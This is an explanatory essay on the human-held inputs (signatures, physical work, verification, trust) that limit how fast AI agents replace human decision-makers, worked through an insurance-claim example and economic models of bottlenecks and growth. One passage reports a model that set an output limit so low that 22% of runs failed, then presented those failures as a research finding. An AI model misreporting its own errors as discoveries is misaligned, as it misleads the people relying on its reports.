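# Which human-held bottlenecks would limit how fast autonomous AI can replace human decision-making

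## What is a human-held bottleneck on AI decision-making?

A human-held bottleneck on AI decision-making is an input that an AI system's decision needs to take effect and that, for now, only people can supply. The input may be a signature, physical work, or other people's willingness to cooperate. For example, an AI system might read a contract better than the company's lawyer and still be unable to sign it.

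Human-held bottlenecks have become more important with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little instruction along the way. Earlier systems mostly produced a score or a draft, and a person did the rest. An agent can do much of the rest too, at least where the work is done through a computer. How fast agents replace human decision-makers therefore depends partly on how capable they are, and partly on which other inputs people still control and for how long.

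A person can be part of a process without being a bottleneck in it. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, David Autor (2026) asks whether anyone would miss the workers if they all stayed at home for a day. The answer is yes as long as some tasks still need people, and in Autor's simple model the value of an extra hour of work then grows as fast as the economy's output. Once machines can do every task, people may still have plenty of work, but an hour of it is worth only the computing it saves. The same test applies to a single process. If a clerk copies an AI's decision from one screen to another, the firm can replace the clerk with a few lines of code, but it cannot do the same with a doctor whose signature makes the decision valid.

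### The five parts of a decision

A decision can be divided into five parts: prediction, judgement, action, the authority to choose, and the duty to answer for the result. The first three come from *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Prediction uses the information one has to produce information one lacks, and judgement works out how much each possible outcome is worth. The same person usually did both, so the distinction was rarely noticeable. Machine learning made prediction inexpensive but left judgement largely unchanged.

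Suppose an elderly patient is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility, and the facility asks the patient's health insurer to pay for two more weeks. The insurer has to decide whether to deny the claim.

- **Predicting what will happen.** Would the patient walk again without the extra weeks? How likely is a fall at home? Records of similar patients bear on both questions.
- **Judging which outcome is better.** Paying for care that the patient did not need costs money, and other members cover it through their premiums. Refusing care that the patient did need may cost that patient the ability to live alone. Someone has to weigh one against the other.
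- **Having the authority to choose.** The insurance contract gives the insurer the right to approve or refuse payment, and the insurer's internal rules pass that right to particular staff. Some American states also require a physician to review a denial.
- **Acting on the choice.** The insurer sends a letter and its payment system closes the claim. If the patient then goes home, somebody has to get them there.
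- **Answering for the result.** The patient can appeal, complain to a regulator or sue. Somebody then has to give reasons, and perhaps pay damages.

A simple calculation shows how the first two parts differ. Suppose a patient needs the extra care with probability *p*, and wrongly refusing care is *k* times as bad as paying for care that nobody needed. The expected harm is *k* × *p* from refusing and 1 − *p* from paying, so the insurer should refuse only when *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1). An insurer that considers the two mistakes equally bad refuses when *p* is below 50%, while one that considers a wrongful refusal nine times as bad refuses only when *p* is below 10%. If both use the same excellent software and it estimates *p* at 20% for the same patient, the first insurer denies the claim and the second pays. Improving the prediction would not settle which insurer is right.

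Even so, a person does not have to judge every claim. A committee could set *k* in an afternoon, and software could apply it for a year. A person has to judge an individual case only when nobody wrote down the relevant judgement beforehand, for example because the committee never considered a patient who is the sole carer for a disabled husband.

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a choice that binds others, as distinct from the skill to make it well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude diagnosed a broken software pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude had done nearly all of the work, but the engineer still held the decision right. Presumably Anthropic could give Claude that right by changing a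 setting, whereas an insurer subject to a state law on physician review could not.

Four inputs are much of the reason these parts stay in human hands. Legal standing, in a broad sense, is the capacity to own, contract, sue, be sued, or hold a licence or office. A system without it cannot hold authority or answer for a result in its own name. Action in the physical world is anything a decision requires a body or a machine to do, such as examining the patient's hip. Verification means finding out whether an AI's output is correct and does what its user wanted. An insurer that skips it relies on a prediction without knowing whether it is right. Trust is the willingness of patients, customers, courts and colleagues to accept a machine's decision.

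Shortages of chips, electricity and training data also limit how far AI spreads, but they are not human-held in this sense. The owners of chip factories and power stations can refuse to sell, but AI systems need computation and electricity from them, which machines supply. These shortages also have little bearing on whether a person or an AI makes a decision, because they affect AI in every role. They raise the cost of an AI that drafts a letter for a claims officer just as they raise the cost of one that decides the claim alone.

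### What agents could do unaided in late 2026

Agents in late 2026 could finish a large minority of substantial computer tasks without help, but their success varied greatly by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects outside AI research,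 in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and counts how often human evaluators rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, with better supporting software as well as a better model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), released on 9 November, presented a successor, Fable 5.2, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) singled out its result on the index as a large and important gain. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published by the evaluation group METR on 30 November, examined assisted work and found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using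 the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

These are measures of skill at a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called the new model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, using a definition that requires expert-level performance at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. Mollick acknowledged that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. Much of what makes a decision take effect falls within those areas.

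### Why a part stays human

A part of a decision may stay human because people do it better, because a rule requires a person, or because others prefer a person. Often more than one of these reasons applies, and a thought experiment can help separate them. Suppose an AI did the step as well as the best human, at lower cost, and everybody knew it. If the human would then be removed from the process, only skill was keeping them there. If the human would remain even after the authorities repealed every rule requiring one, they are there because somebody wants a person.

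A human advantage in skill disappears one task at a time, usually without any announcement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded them by the standards its employees have to meet. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every one of their outputs would have needed rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did worst where the work called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a discovery about the models under test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard.

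However, the researchers had already removed basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. Better output was enough to bring about the change, without amending a law or winning over a sceptical public. The insurer's prediction about the hip could be automated in the same way, one type of injury at a time.

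Rules end differently, when a legislature amends a statute, a court reinterprets it, or a company rewrites its own policy. Better AI gives these bodies a reason to act, but the rule stands until they do. An insurer subject to a physician review requirement would have to comply even if its software outperformed every doctor on its staff, and could stop once the requirement was repealed, even if the software were mediocre. The change can therefore happen overnight, many years before or after the technology is ready. A rule can also lose its practical effect without being repealed, if the reviewing physician comes to approve whatever the software recommends.

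Preferences for human decision-makers are harder to predict, partly because people hold them for different reasons. One patient wants a doctor to decide because she thinks doctors make fewer mistakes, and a good enough record from AI could change her mind. Another wants to hear a refusal from someone who could imagine being refused, and a more accurate machine wouldn't satisfy that wish. If human review makes an insurance policy more expensive, some people with either preference will buy the cheaper policy anyway. People also need some power to act on their preferences. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer that chooses the insurer, so a patient's wish for a human reviewer may never reach anyone who has a reason to act on it.

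Because the reasons for keeping a human decision-maker overlap, removing one may have no visible effect. Even if software outperforms physicians, a physician stays in place if the law still requires one. If the law then changes, the insurer may keep the physician for a few more years because patients who deal with a doctor file fewer lawsuits. Someone who forecast the change from the software's performance alone would have missed both the legal delay and the insurer's.

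### Delay and ceiling

A human step can slow the replacement of human decision-makers (a delay) or prevent it (a ceiling). The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti modelled this difference for a whole economy in 2025, in work that Autor describes. In one of their scenarios, automation reaches every task and growth explodes. In another, the explosion still comes, but slowly, because the rate of automation rises only over time. In the last, some tasks always need people, and growth falls back to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the early years, the slow scenario and the one where some tasks always need people might be hard to tell apart, because people are still doing some of the work in both.

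Skill is roughly a delay, while rules and preferences are roughly ceilings, but there are exceptions. People might permanently keep an edge in some kind of judgement, which would make that skill a ceiling, though The Rundown AI reports that one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in research ideas. A rule is a ceiling while it is in force, but if it is later repealed, it will look like a delay in hindsight. A patient's preference for a person who could imagine being refused is perhaps the best candidate for a real ceiling, because a person is what the patient wants.

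Any claim that a step is a ceiling should therefore include how long the ceiling lasts and which decisions it covers. If a law requires a physician for denials, the insurer can still let software approve claims by itself. Even for denials, the insurer can automate the prediction, most of the judgement and the letter, and keep one physician for the review. That physician's job is then safe for as long as the law lasts, and the insurer can issue denials only as fast as the physician can read the files.

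## Why can one human step hold back an otherwise automated process?

A human step can hold back an automated process because its time, cost and error rate stay the same however much the other steps improve. How much this matters depends on what one measures. For example, a physician's review might limit an insurer's speed and make up nearly all of its costs, yet give the physician no power to ask for more money.

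### Speed

Suppose an insurer spends 60 minutes of work on a claim. A physician reviews the file for 6 minutes, and other staff spend 54 minutes collecting records, comparing the patient with similar ones and writing the letter. If an AI does the other staff's work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.54 minutes. The physician's review still takes 6 minutes, so the claim takes 6.54 minutes in total, which is only about 9.2 times faster than before.

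A faster AI would hardly help. One that worked 1,000 times faster than the staff would bring the total down to 6.05 minutes. Even an AI that took no time would leave the 6 minutes of review, which limits the gain to a factor of 10. But halving the review to 3 minutes would raise the gain from a factor of 9.2 to 17.

This is Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl on how little extra processors help when part of a program has to run one step at a time. If *f* is the fraction of the original time that stays as it was, and the rest becomes *N* times faster, the overall speed-up is

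*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*)

which approaches 1/*f* as *N* grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents. The agents take the place of the processors, and the part of a job that is new, and so needs human thought, takes the place of *f*. Everything then depends on *f*, which *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay about medical work, treats as the great unknown. If a quarter of a job stays as it is, the ceiling is four, and if a tenth does, it is ten.

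Amdahl's law describes how long one claim takes, but an insurer may care more about how many claims it can decide in a day. If the physician was already reading files all day, at ten an hour, adding the AI doesn't increase the number of claims the insurer decides. A second physician would double that number, although each claim would still take 6.54 minutes. So where several people can do the human step in parallel, it limits volume only while there are too few of them.

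The insurer could also use the AI's speed to take on more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which calculates how much more work can be done in a fixed amount of time. The insurer might, for example, have the AI check thousands of old claims for mistakes, which nobody had time to do before. That would be useful, but it wouldn't get the patient with the broken hip an answer any sooner.

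### How far fast work makes up for slow work

Economists usually leave open a question to which Amdahl's law has a fixed answer, namely how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Their standard tool is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two inputs it looks like this:

*Y* = ((1 − *f*) × *N*^*r* + *f* × *H*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

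*Y* is output, *N* is the speed of the AI's part and *H* is the speed of the human part. All three equal 1 before automation. The weight *f* is again the human share of the original time. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below one, a shortage of either input holds output back.

If σ is one half, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/((1 − *f*)/*N* + *f*/*H*). This is Amdahl's law when the physician's speed is unchanged at *H* = 1. With the insurer's numbers, *Y* is 1/(0.009 + 0.1), or 9.2, as before.

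Other values of σ give very different ceilings. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for tasks in the American economy. Published estimates for capital and labour are almost always below one, and they argue that those estimates are an upper bound for tasks, because firms can also switch tasks from people to machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour. If the human part has a weight of 10% and the AI becomes infinitely fast, these values imply the following limits:

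| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.45 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 10 |
| 0.87 | about 4.9 million |

The range from 0.45 to 0.87 covers everything from a severe bottleneck to almost none. These figures also come from whole economies, and a single insurance claim may behave quite differently. If the physician is there for her medical knowledge, a good AI summary of the file could replace some of her effort, and σ might be fairly high. If she is there because the law requires a physician's signature, σ is practically zero for that step, since no number of well-drafted letters can replace the signature. Jones and Tonetti call a task a "weak link" when it can limit the output of the whole in this way, and in their model every task is a weak link.

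### Cost

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how work that doesn't get faster becomes more expensive relative to work that does. The classic example is a string quartet. A Beethoven quartet takes four people as long to play today as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen many times over, because otherwise they would have left for jobs where productivity was growing. Concerts therefore became expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this cost disease.

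At the insurer, this effect starts even before anyone's pay changes. Suppose staff time costs $0.50 a minute and physician time costs $3. A claim then costs $45, with $27 for staff and $18 for the physician's review, so the review is 40% of the total. If an AI does the staff's work for a hundredth of the cost, the total falls to $18.27 and the review's share rises to 98.5%. Now suppose hospitals also use AI, earn more from each physician and double their physicians' pay. The insurer has to match that pay or lose its reviewers, so the cost of a claim rises to $36.27 even as the software keeps getting cheaper.

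According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. AI could likewise do most of the work in a claims department while accounting for about 1% of its costs.

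The insurer still pays 59% less per claim than it did at the start, so a share of 98.5% can sound worse than it is. Under Baumol's argument, the insurer can still buy as many reviews as it can afford. Cost disease also depends on buyers still wanting the slow work in its old form. Recordings let millions of people hear a quartet without another performance, and most of those people found recordings good enough.

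### Quality

Speed and cost leave out the possibility that one step ruins all the others. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this idea. Each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the task on average. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

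output ∝ *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Ten steps at 0.99 multiply to 0.90. If one step falls to 0.5, the product is 0.46, and it could not exceed 0.5 even if the other nine were perfect.

Because the qualities of the steps multiply, better machines also make the remaining human step more valuable. Suppose an AI does nine steps and a physician does the tenth. If each AI step has a quality of 0.9, their product is 0.39, so improving the physician's work by one percentage point adds 0.39 points to the result. If each AI step improves to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.91 points. David Autor made this argument in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes him as saying that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster increases "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

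The order of the steps also matters, because a mistake at the end destroys more finished work than a mistake at the beginning. The most skilled worker should therefore come last. In Kremer's example of Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepares the canvas, another paints most of the figure, and Rembrandt adds the face and hands. This is a reason to have a physician review a claim last, but only while she is more reliable than the software. If she is tired and makes more mistakes than the software does, she is the weak step in the process.

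Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't make one good one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* describes a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. Inexpensive software could move some tasks into that group. If a program is right 90% of the time, the majority answer from three runs is right 97% of the time, provided their errors are independent. They often won't be, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

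Unlike most steps, a review can also repair earlier ones. Nine steps that each succeed 99% of the time produce a sound decision 91% of the time. A physician who corrects half of the bad decisions and spoils none of the good ones raises that to 96%. In Kremer's formula, a tenth step can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, so the formula understates what a good reviewer adds.

### What the worker does with the time saved

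Kremer, for simplicity, gives each task to a different worker. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) have one worker divide a fixed amount of time among all the tasks, so a machine that takes over one task frees time for the others. In aleximas's simple version of the model, from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of a manual task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and a machine does a task at a fixed quality θ for a fixed rent. Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best to split the day evenly among the manual tasks.

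Call the worker's original quality 1 on each of *n* tasks. After machines take over *k* of them, each remaining task gets *n*/(*n* − *k*) times as much of the worker's time, and output is

θ^*k* × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

With ten tasks and one machine, the nine remaining tasks each get 11% more time. If the machine is as good as the worker was, output rises to about 2.6 times what it was, because 1.11 is multiplied across nine tasks. Output stays the same even if the machine's quality is only 39% of the worker's.

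The model also explains why a firm may automate several tasks at once or none at all. Suppose each machine matches the worker's old quality and costs three units of output to rent. One machine raises output from 1 to 2.6, two raise it to just under 6, and three raise it to 12.1, against total rents of 3, 6 and 9. The firm would therefore lose by renting one or two machines but gain by renting three. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms can adopt machines in bundles like this even when the machines improve smoothly.

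Partial automation can raise pay because each hour of the remaining work becomes more valuable, but whether jobs survive depends on how much demand grows. In an example from aleximas, ten workers who each make one calculator a day become able to make ten each. The firm then needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but it hires more if lower prices attract enough new customers. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that demand for human work rises when machines do some steps of a complex task and falls when they do all of them. A reader commenting on the aleximas post suggested that workers might become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs, because a firm gains far more from automating the last task, which lets it save the whole salary, than from automating the first.

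The weak point is the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time, because the benefit of extra focus must eventually run out, probably quite early for routine claims. A physician who spends an hour on a file instead of six minutes may notice more, but her review will not be ten times better. *Workflows and Automation* suggests another reason the first few machines might add little. People get better at a task partly by doing related ones, so they may keep doing work that a machine could take over. A physician who no longer reads raw medical records could become worse at judging summaries of them.

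Amdahl's law and the O-ring models also have opposite implications for the physician's review. The insurer should shorten it to maximise speed but lengthen it to maximise quality. Suppose that cutting the review from 6 minutes to 3 lowers its quality from 0.99 to 0.5. The insurer would decide claims almost twice as fast but get only about half as much value from each, so the value it produces per minute would fall by about 7%. If quality fell only to 0.9, the shorter review would produce much more value per minute. The insurer therefore can't use either approach to choose the best review length without knowing how quality changes with time.

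### When the checks in between disappear

The order of tasks plays no part in Gans and Goldfarb's results. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, put the steps in sequence, and people in the middle of the sequence then fare much worse. When an AI does a single step, a person has to check the output. When it does several adjacent steps, a person checks only the last. The authors call such a run an AI chain. If any step in it fails, the AI tries the whole run again. The expected human time is therefore the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds:

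expected time = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ)

One of their examples has three steps, with times treated here as minutes. The first takes a person 25 minutes. The AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking its work also takes 25 minutes. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 minutes, while the AI succeeds 90% of the time and its work takes 4 minutes to check. If the firm minimizes human time on each step separately, a person does the first two, the AI does the third, and the total is 35.4 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the expected total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI fails about three times in four, but each attempt takes only four minutes to check, so the firm saves time by giving it even the middle step, which a person does much better.

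The example also shows how much time a legal requirement can add when it falls in the middle of a process. If a rule reserved the second step for a person, the firm could no longer form the chain, and the total would go back to 35.4 minutes. The rule would add nearly 20 minutes, even though the reserved step takes only 6. The firm would then have good reason to move that step to the end, where the same person could also do the final check.

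For similar reasons, two processes with the same steps in a different order can differ in how much AI they use. In another example, the AI is fairly good at two of four steps. The firm chains those two if they are next to each other, but uses no AI if they alternate with the hard ones. Small improvements in the AI may also change nothing until one makes a longer chain worthwhile, and the firm then hands over several steps together.

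Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for with two lists of work steps, one covering American occupations and the other covering business processes in the order practitioners perform them. In both, steps done by AI were next to each other more often than would be expected by chance. Among similar kinds of work in the occupational data, a step was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the step just before or after it was. However, the chains of AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps for occupations and 1.16 for business processes.

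The evidence for the effect of scattered steps is mixed. Business processes whose AI-suitable steps were more dispersed used less AI, but the occupational data showed no clear effect. The occupational list doesn't record the order of tasks, so the order came from a language model, which may have made the result less clear. All of these findings are correlations.

The model depends on the person at the end noticing every failure, and taking the same time to do so however long the chain is. This is reasonable for a computer program that either runs or doesn't, but less plausible for an insurance denial, where a mistake in the patient's records at the second step may not show in a well-written letter at the ninth. The model also assumes one human check at the end of every chain, so it cannot be used to predict when that check will disappear.

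Demirer and colleagues are also less optimistic about pay than Gans and Goldfarb. The person at the end of a chain needs only enough skill to check the final output, so the firm may be able to hire someone cheaper. Both accounts could be right about the same office. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that keeping tasks bundled can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that supplied part of the work. The insurer might keep its physician, perhaps at higher pay, and dismiss the nurse who prepared her files.

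### Who keeps the gain

Being necessary doesn't always give someone bargaining power. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that inventors often earn little from their inventions because making money from them also takes what he called complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff, a licence or a reputation. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever holds a complementary asset that is hard to get. One of Teece's examples is the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s but left the business within a decade after losing out to competitors such as General Electric that were better at selling and servicing medical equipment.

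In the insurance example, AI cuts the cost of a claim from $45 to $18.27 if physicians' pay stays the same. If several companies sell equally good claims software, competition pushes its price down towards the 27 cents it costs to run, so the companies keep almost none of the $26.73 saving. If only one company can make the software work, it can charge much more.

The physicians could in principle take the whole saving by raising their fee from $18 to $44.73, which would leave the insurer no worse off than before it had the software. But they would have to be scarce or act together. If thousands of licensed physicians are willing to review files for $18, one who asks for $44 loses the work because the insurer can hire another. The saving then stays with the insurer, or goes to its members if insurers compete on premiums. The scarce asset may well be the insurer's own licence or its contracts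 with hospitals.

Bargaining power also depends on what happens if the two sides fail to agree. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that when full automation becomes credible, the worker's contribution may become more valuable even as the firm's alternative to a deal improves. If the insurer could persuade the legislature to drop the physician requirement next year, a physician who asked for too much this year would give the insurer a reason to try.

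Teece's argument can fail because scarce assets can become less scarce. High fees attract newcomers, and a state can license more reviewers or accept those from other states. Firms also look for ways to do without an expensive asset.

### Leaving the step out

These limits apply to a process as it stands, but a firm can often change the process. Demirer and colleagues say they hold the set of steps fixed, with none added or removed. Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed range of tasks, although they allow for new ways of doing each one, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor. Amdahl's ceiling of 10 likewise holds only if every claim goes to the physician.

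Suppose instead that the insurer lets software approve 80% of claims and sends the other 20% to the physician. The average claim then takes 0.54 minutes of AI time and 1.2 minutes of physician time. This makes the insurer 34 times faster than at the start, and faster AI could raise that to at most 50 times. In exchange, the insurer accepts that it will pay some claims the physician would have refused. The physician works no faster, and no rule has to be repealed, since many rules on physician review cover only denials.

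Whether a review is worth its $18 cost depends on the size of the claim. For a $50 walking frame, a review pays for itself only if the physician would refuse more than 36% of such claims. For two weeks of nursing care at $5,000, it pays for itself if she would refuse more than about one in 280. So the insurer has reason to drop the review for small claims long before it does for large ones. If the physician's pay then doubles, reviewing the walking frame is worthwhile only if she would refuse more than 72% of claims. By making the human step more expensive, cost disease gives the insurer more reason to avoid it.

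A more drastic change would remove the insurer's decision. The insurer could pay the nursing facility a fixed sum for each broken hip, however long the patient stays. It would then have no request for two more weeks to approve or deny, and no denial for a physician to sign. Somebody would still have to judge whether the patient could manage at home, but that job would fall to the facility, which would lose money on every extra day.

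## How much would human steps slow the whole economy?

Human steps could hold economic growth close to its usual pace for decades, but only while some essential tasks still need people. An insurer can redesign its business to avoid a physician's review, but an economy can't do without food, electricity or medical care. Economists therefore disagree mainly about whether and how soon machines will do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from seventy years of American automation and expect growth to speed up gradually. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will become able to do all work and asks what people would then earn.

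### Seventy years of automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. If a machine works ten times as fast as a person and costs eight times as much per hour, the firm uses the machine. Firms switch as soon as the machine can do the task for the same cost as a person, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while people's ability at the task stays about the same.

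This leads to a formula for productivity growth, meaning growth in output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain:

productivity growth = *b* + *s* × *g*

Here *b* is the growth that would remain if machines improved no faster than people, *s* is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital, and *g* is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that *b* was at most −0.1% a year and *g* at least 3.6 percentage points. With *s* at 35%, these figures give roughly the actual growth of 1.2% a year. The estimates are from the March 2026 version of the paper; in the January draft, *g* was at least 5 points.

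They also calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over a task that people still did in 1950. American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, or essentially all of it according to the January draft. Better machines would have kept making the already automated tasks cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%.

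No official statistics show how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In January, Jones and Tonetti called this method the key "weak link" in their results. In the March version, halving ChatGPT's estimated rate of automation lowers the minimum value of *g* from 3.6 points to 0.1 and removes most of the evidence that automation drove growth.

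### The next forty years

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward. Automation raises output, some of the extra output funds research, research improves machines, and firms use the better machines for more tasks. Growth speeds up, but in the January draft income per person is only 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The corresponding figures are 3% and 13% in the March version, and 4% and 15% in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May. The projections changed little between January and March even though the elasticity of substitution, σ, fell from 0.5 to 0.3, presumably because Jones and Tonetti refitted the rest of the model to the same history.

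A simpler calculation helps explain why the gains are so small. Suppose machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts, while every other task stayed as it was. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, the CES formula implies that output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work a person could do at a computer makes up about a third of the economy. The table shows the gain from automating a third or half of the economy without limit.

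| σ | Gain from a third of the economy | Gain from half of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 700% |

In an example from Jones's essay of the same title as the talk, AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That increase matches a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports from a later version of the model.

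Even the smaller gains could feel large if they came quickly. A 50% rise over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth. The calculation also leaves out inventions that might come from unlimited cognitive work, such as robots that could take over the other tasks.

The long-run outcome depends on who does the last few tasks. When Jones and Tonetti base their three scenarios on past automation, all three look the same for about 75 years, then diverge, more in how income is divided than in growth. If people always keep some tasks (3% in the simulation), the machines' output becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people doing those tasks. If machines do everything, all income goes to the machines' owners. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, they still keep about 64% of income.

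An earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had a similar result. People earn about two-thirds of income while doing a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero. This happens because of cost disease, in which growth depends less on what the economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must stay with people. The simulated economy already differs from the real one in 2020, when it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual rate.

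The difference between the slow and fast simulations comes down to how strongly growth feeds on itself. On the path where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ:

Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *G*

Here *p* is the rate at which people get better at tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *G* is total growth (3%, including population growth). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. An *x* of 1.7%, the historical average, gives a Φ of about 1, while the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. The American economy is therefore close to the threshold, and could be on either side of it if ChatGPT's estimates are modestly wrong.

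### If AI can do every task

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can eventually do any kind of work, with robots for the physical part, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. In this model, bottleneck work must expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. All other work is supplementary. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include energy production, science and "decision making". Examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, more surprisingly, judicial work.

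Under these assumptions, machines end up taking on every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people made some decision that the economy needed. As computing power made everything else plentiful, that decision would increasingly limit output, until computers were more valuable for making it than for anything else. People might still do some bottleneck work alongside the machines, or supplementary work that nobody finds worth automating.

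Pay would then depend on the cost of computing. If $50 of computing could reproduce an hour of a physician's review, an insurer would have no reason to pay a physician more than $50 an hour. A judge might keep her job because her pay was too low to make replacing her worthwhile. When all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the supply of computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from each unit. Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which tends to zero as *Q* grows.

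Restrepo cites rough estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 as of 2023. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take about 16 years to match human brains at the lower estimate, or 23 years at the higher one. Even then, labour's share of income could be about half.

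Workers' pay need not fall even if their share of income shrinks. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a separate economy and carry on as before. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if workers would have to compete with AI companies for land or energy.

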